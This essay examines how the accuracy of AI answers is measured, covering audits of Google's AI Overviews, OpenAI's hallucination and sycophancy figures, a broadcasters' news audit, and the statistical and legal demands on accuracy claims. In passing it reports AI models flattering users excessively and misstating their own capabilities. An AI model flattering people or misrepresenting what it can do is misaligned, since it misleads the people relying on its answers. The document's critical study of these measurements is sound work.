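Google shows generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results of many searches. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi measured their accuracy by running SimpleQA's 4,326 questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, estimates that the remaining 9% amounts to "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour.

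### How Oumi tested AI Overviews

Oumi used software that imitated a person using a browser, saved a screenshot of each overview and converted it to text. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer key. A second model, Oumi's HallOumi++, checked whether the cited web pages supported each sentence.

The population is the AI Overviews that Google produces for SimpleQA's questions, which people wrote to be difficult for earlier models. An overview counts as correct if it answers the question correctly, even if other details in it are wrong. For example, if the question asks for the year of a treaty, an overview that gives the right year but invents one of the signatories still counts as correct.

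The 91% figure also excludes some overviews. Oumi retried searches that produced no overview, and it analysed only overviews whose citations all pointed to passages it could find. Oumi doesn't report how many overviews remained. If it could assess 80% of the overviews Google produced, accuracy across all of them could be between 73% and 93%.

Oumi gives no confidence interval. With all 4,326 questions, the 95% interval would extend about 0.9 percentage points either way and would apply only to questions like SimpleQA's.

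Critics asked how one AI system could check another. Oumi replied that people had checked a small sample of both graders' verdicts by hand, but it reports results only for the citation grader. On 25 accurate overviews, that grader made no false-positive judgments and about 3% false-negative ones. The 3% is probably a share of sentences, since one overview in 25 would be 4%. Because all 25 overviews were accurate, this check could not show how often the correctness grader marks a wrong answer as correct. Oumi also identifies the correctness grader as GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another.

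The correctness grader is probably not the audit's main weakness, because comparing a short answer with a key is much easier than checking free text. If the grader passed 98% of correct overviews and anywhere from 5% to 30% of wrong ones, the standard correction for grader errors would put true accuracy between 90% and 92%.

Faults in the answer key could matter more. The SimpleQA paper estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty. If the key was wrong on those questions and Google's overviews were right, a third of the overviews' apparent errors would actually be errors in the key.

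The audit is much stronger as a comparison between the two dates. Both rounds used the same questions, and a six-point rise is far more than chance would produce with samples of about this size, so the overviews clearly got better at answering SimpleQA's questions.

Over the same period, the share of correct overviews with at least one claim that the cited sources did not support rose from 37% to 56%. By February, 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, compared with about 54% in October, as the Times figures imply. An unsupported claim can still be true, and Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have read text beyond the cited passages. The result therefore measures how well a reader can verify an overview from its links.

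### From 9% to tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times article gives Google's volume as more than 5 trillion searches a year. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million an hour, or about 860,000 a minute.

This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, that every overview answers a factual question, and that users' questions are as difficult as SimpleQA's. It also counts every failure recorded by the grader as a real error. The next table shows the total under different assumptions. Only the first row uses the article's figures, and the others are illustrations.

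| Searches that show an overview | Overviews with a checkable claim | Of those, wrong | Errors an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 80% | 9% | 21 million |
| 20% | 80% | 9% | 8 million |
| 20% | 80% | 3% | 3 million |

With a 9% error rate, the total reaches 20 million errors an hour only if at least 39% of all searches show an overview with a checkable claim. Three million an hour would still be a lot, but that figure would be as much a guess as the others. Google could use its own logs to count how many searches show an overview, instead of assuming a percentage. People would have to read a sample of overviews to estimate how many contain a checkable claim and how many of those are wrong.

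### Google's objection, and an audit that would answer it

Google told the Times that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". According to Oumi, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set whose answers its researchers checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points on the two tests.

That reply partly answers the complaint about incorrect information, but not the one about what people search for, because SimpleQA Verified is a selection from the same questions. Google has not answered the second complaint with better data either. The Times reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working alone. Google said AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results, but a test of the model alone cannot show how accurate AI Overviews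 are.

Users' questions are probably easier than SimpleQA's on average, which would make the true error rate lower than 9%. But some real searches are hard because they concern recent events, and SimpleQA, which dates from 2024, has no questions about later events. The Times article opens with a man who searched for when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above an article about it.

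A probability sample of overviews could settle the matter. The target population might be every overview Google showed to users in the United States in one month. The frame would be a log of the overviews as displayed, because Google can generate a different answer to the same search seconds later. If two thirds of overviews contained a checkable claim, Google would draw 6,000 at random to get about 4,000 for checking. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about ±0.7 points, which is narrow enough to tell 9% from 3%. An extra sample of overviews about health or money would allow separate figures for those topics.

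Reviewers would check every claim in each overview against evidence from the day the overview appeared, and they would need sources beyond the ones it cites. For example, Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the overview's three sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a reviewer who read only that page might have accepted the wrong one. Reviewing all 4,000 overviews once would take 1,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

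An outside auditor has no access to Google's log, but could recruit a random panel of people willing to record the overviews they see. Because one person's searches tend to be alike, the panel would need to record more overviews than a random sample from the log to reach the same precision. The results could also be biased, since people who agree to take part may search differently from those who refuse. Even so, the panel would reflect real searches much more closely than a benchmark does.

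### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic

For the release of GPT-5, OpenAI ran the test of ChatGPT traffic mentioned earlier, using prompts it describes as representative of real conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an automatic grader with web access checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. It found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 22.0% of o3's. For the faster gpt-5-main, 9.6% of claims contained errors and 11.6% of answers contained at least one major error.

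The 4.8% excludes answers whose only errors are minor, whereas the claim figures include minor errors. Based on OpenAI's count of correct claims, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, of which about 0.34 were wrong. The share of answers with any error could therefore be anywhere from 4.8% to about 34%, depending on how the errors are spread across answers.

These figures are more relevant to users than a benchmark score because the target population is close to the one they would care about. However, OpenAI does not report how it drew the prompts, how many it used, or any confidence intervals. Estimating a 4.5% error rate to within half a percentage point would require about 6,600 independent claims. If claims in the same answer had a correlation of 0.1, it would require about 10,900 claims from roughly 1,450 answers.

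OpenAI validated the grader by having people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is some evidence that the grader is good, but nobody reports rechecking the claims on which the people and the grader agreed, or looking for claims the grader had failed to extract.

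The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates. If the grader marked 4.5% of the claims wrong and people disagreed with it on 25%, then people must have marked at least 20.5% wrong. That would contradict the finding that the grader catches more errors than people do. Most likely, the validation claims contained more suspected errors than ordinary answers do. If so, the agreement rate on ordinary answers could be quite different.

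A few false alarms would distort the comparison between models. Suppose the grader caught every error but also wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims. False alarms would then account for 43% of gpt-5-thinking's recorded errors and 14% of o3's. The true error rates would be 2.6% and 10.9%, so gpt-5-thinking would have cut errors by 77%, compared with the 65% that OpenAI reports. Other kinds of grader error could bias the comparison the other way. Rechecking a random sample of each model's claims would let OpenAI correct both error rates.

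The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the prompts. On the ChatGPT prompts, o3's claims were wrong 2.8 times as often as gpt-5-thinking's. On LongFact and FActScore, two public tests that ask for long factual answers, OpenAI reports a ratio of more than five. On SimpleQA without web access, o3 answered 46% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking 40%, a ratio of only 1.15. The tests also used different graders and units.

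OpenAI measured sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, in a random sample of gpt-5-main's responses during early trials with real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. A factual audit could sample answers the same way, although checking facts takes longer than recognising flattery.

Later figures can't simply be combined with the 2025 ones to show a trend. Aigazine reports results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which again used prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations. In these results, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, down from 4.5% in the original test, but 7.3% of its answers contained a major error, up from 4.8%. The model was nominally the same, so the prompts, the grader or the definitions had probably changed. Within the later test, GPT-5.2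 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures, with 0.8% of claims incorrect and a major error in 5.8% of answers.

### Tests built from difficult and flagged conversations

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured how often the new answers contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use and are not estimates of them. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on cases flagged by users.

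This set includes only conversations in which a user noticed and reported a real or apparent mistake by an earlier model. Convincing errors that nobody noticed and the many answers that users had no reason to flag have no chance of selection, so weighting the set cannot produce an accuracy estimate for all answers.

A flagged set can also favour the newer model, much as SimpleQA Verified may have been unfair to GPT-4o. Suppose an old and a new model each get 5% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. If users flag the old model's errors and it repeats them all when retested, it will get every question in the flagged set wrong, while the new model will get only about 5% wrong, even though the two are equally accurate. The effect on OpenAI's comparison is surely smaller, because models don't repeat every error, and it would arise only if GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models whose answers users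 had flagged. Auditors can avoid this bias by comparing models on a random sample of conversations.

Flagged conversations and test sets chosen for difficulty are nevertheless useful for checking whether a known problem has been fixed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a new set of mental-health conversations, which OpenAI built around cases its models handled badly. The August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable responses to 27% of them, and the October version to 93%. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% between the same two versions, so the large gain on the mental-health set did not indicate a gain in factual recall.

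A "hallucination rate" can refer to something other than factual accuracy. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI also writes in the post that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The benchmark scores differ by about the same factor, so the benchmark apparently tests the model's claims about its own abilities rather than its claims about the world.

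Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed Astra's figure to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and setup. Variation of that size could halve or double a rate of 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. If the test had 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% interval from about 2.8% to 6.3%.

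GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and none of the figures above measure GPT-6.2's accuracy.

### News answers and financial reports

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

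The broadcasters chose a common set of 30 questions, so the results describe answers to those questions, not to a random sample of what people ask about the news. The 45% figure, often quoted as an error rate, includes accurate answers that were poorly sourced, so the 20% figure is the one to use for factual accuracy.

The main results cover 2,709 answers, about 90 to each question. If the answers were independent, the 20% would have a margin of ±1.5 points. But if a question is confusing or the news has just changed, many assistants will make the same mistake in many languages. Even a correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same question would produce a design effect of about 5.5 and widen the margin to ±3.5 points. A future audit would be more precise if it asked ten times as many questions and checked fewer answers to each.

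The audit is good evidence that serious errors were common across languages and assistants in mid-2025, but the assistants have changed since then. The audit also can't show how often users received wrong answers about the news. To measure that, auditors would need to draw a random sample of news questions from the assistants' logs and have journalists judge the answers users saw.

A finance study comes closer to the map makers' procedure, though for a narrower kind of output. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list the sources, topics and analytical methods in thousands of stock analysts' reports, which they had split into segments of fewer than 2,000 characters. Two research assistants checked the model's output for 198 randomly drawn segments and found error rates of 2.81% for sources, 10.75% for topics and 8.73% for methods.

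The population is the output the model produced for the study. The sample was random, and people who could read the same text as the model provided the reference labels. These labels show whether the model described the report correctly, not whether the report was right about the company. The paper's main text gives the error rates without intervals. If each segment counts as one independent check, the 95% interval is about 7% to 16% for topics and about 1% to 6% for sources.

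Xue and colleagues needed the labels to test whether reports citing the data provider FactSet became broader in scope after FactSet added an AI assistant, and they found increases of 21% to 26%. A steady error rate in the labels would barely affect this comparison, but one that rose with the use of FactSet could create a false effect. They found no significant difference in errors by date or by use of FactSet. But if the 198 segments were split into two equal groups, the margin of error on a difference in topic error rates would be almost nine percentage points, so the check could have missed a fairly large difference. Cutting that margin to three points would take about 820 segments in each group.

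### Accuracy claims and the law

Regulators have begun to question accuracy figures in advertising. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated the rate accurately.

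Under the settlement, formally an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. The settlement does not set a required level of accuracy.

The sample needed to support the claim depends on how the rate is defined. If it means fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 random summaries without finding a severe hallucination, by the rule of three. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If the rate counts individual statements and a summary contains 20 of them, about 15,000 summaries without a severe hallucination would be enough. The advertised number would be the same, but the second definition would allow a severe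 hallucination in up to 1 in 5,000 summaries.

These sample sizes assume that reviewers catch every severe hallucination. If they caught only 80%, the audit would need 375,000 summaries instead of 300,000. A more realistic audit of 5,000 summaries that found no severe hallucinations would support a claim of fewer than 60 per 100,000.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on fewer products. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their makers must state in the instructions how accurate the systems are and which metrics they used. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. They do not usually include general chatbots or search summaries, so the duty would not normally have applied to AI Overviews.

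Article 15 does not specify how to draw a test sample or how precise the declared figure must be. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting standards to fill in the technical details, including one on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standard accepted a score on any convenient test set, a company could meet it without knowing how accurate its system is in use.

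Suppose a company wants to declare that its system is at least 95% accurate. The number of checks it needs depends on how far the system's true accuracy exceeds 95%. If the true accuracy is 98%, about 250 random checks give the company an 80% chance of demonstrating the claim with 95% confidence. If it is 96%, the company needs about 2,740 checks for the same chance. The Act also calls for documentation of accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom a system is meant to be used. Each group needs its own sample, so five groups at 98% accuracy would take about 1,250 checks in total.

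Before release, the maker has no log of real use to sample from, but can draw cases at random from places where the system will operate, such as applications received by several employers over the past year, and declare that the accuracy figure applies to cases like those. The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically and their makers to monitor performance after release. If those records include the system's outputs, the maker can use them as a sampling frame and draw a new random sample at regular intervals to check whether the declared accuracy still holds.
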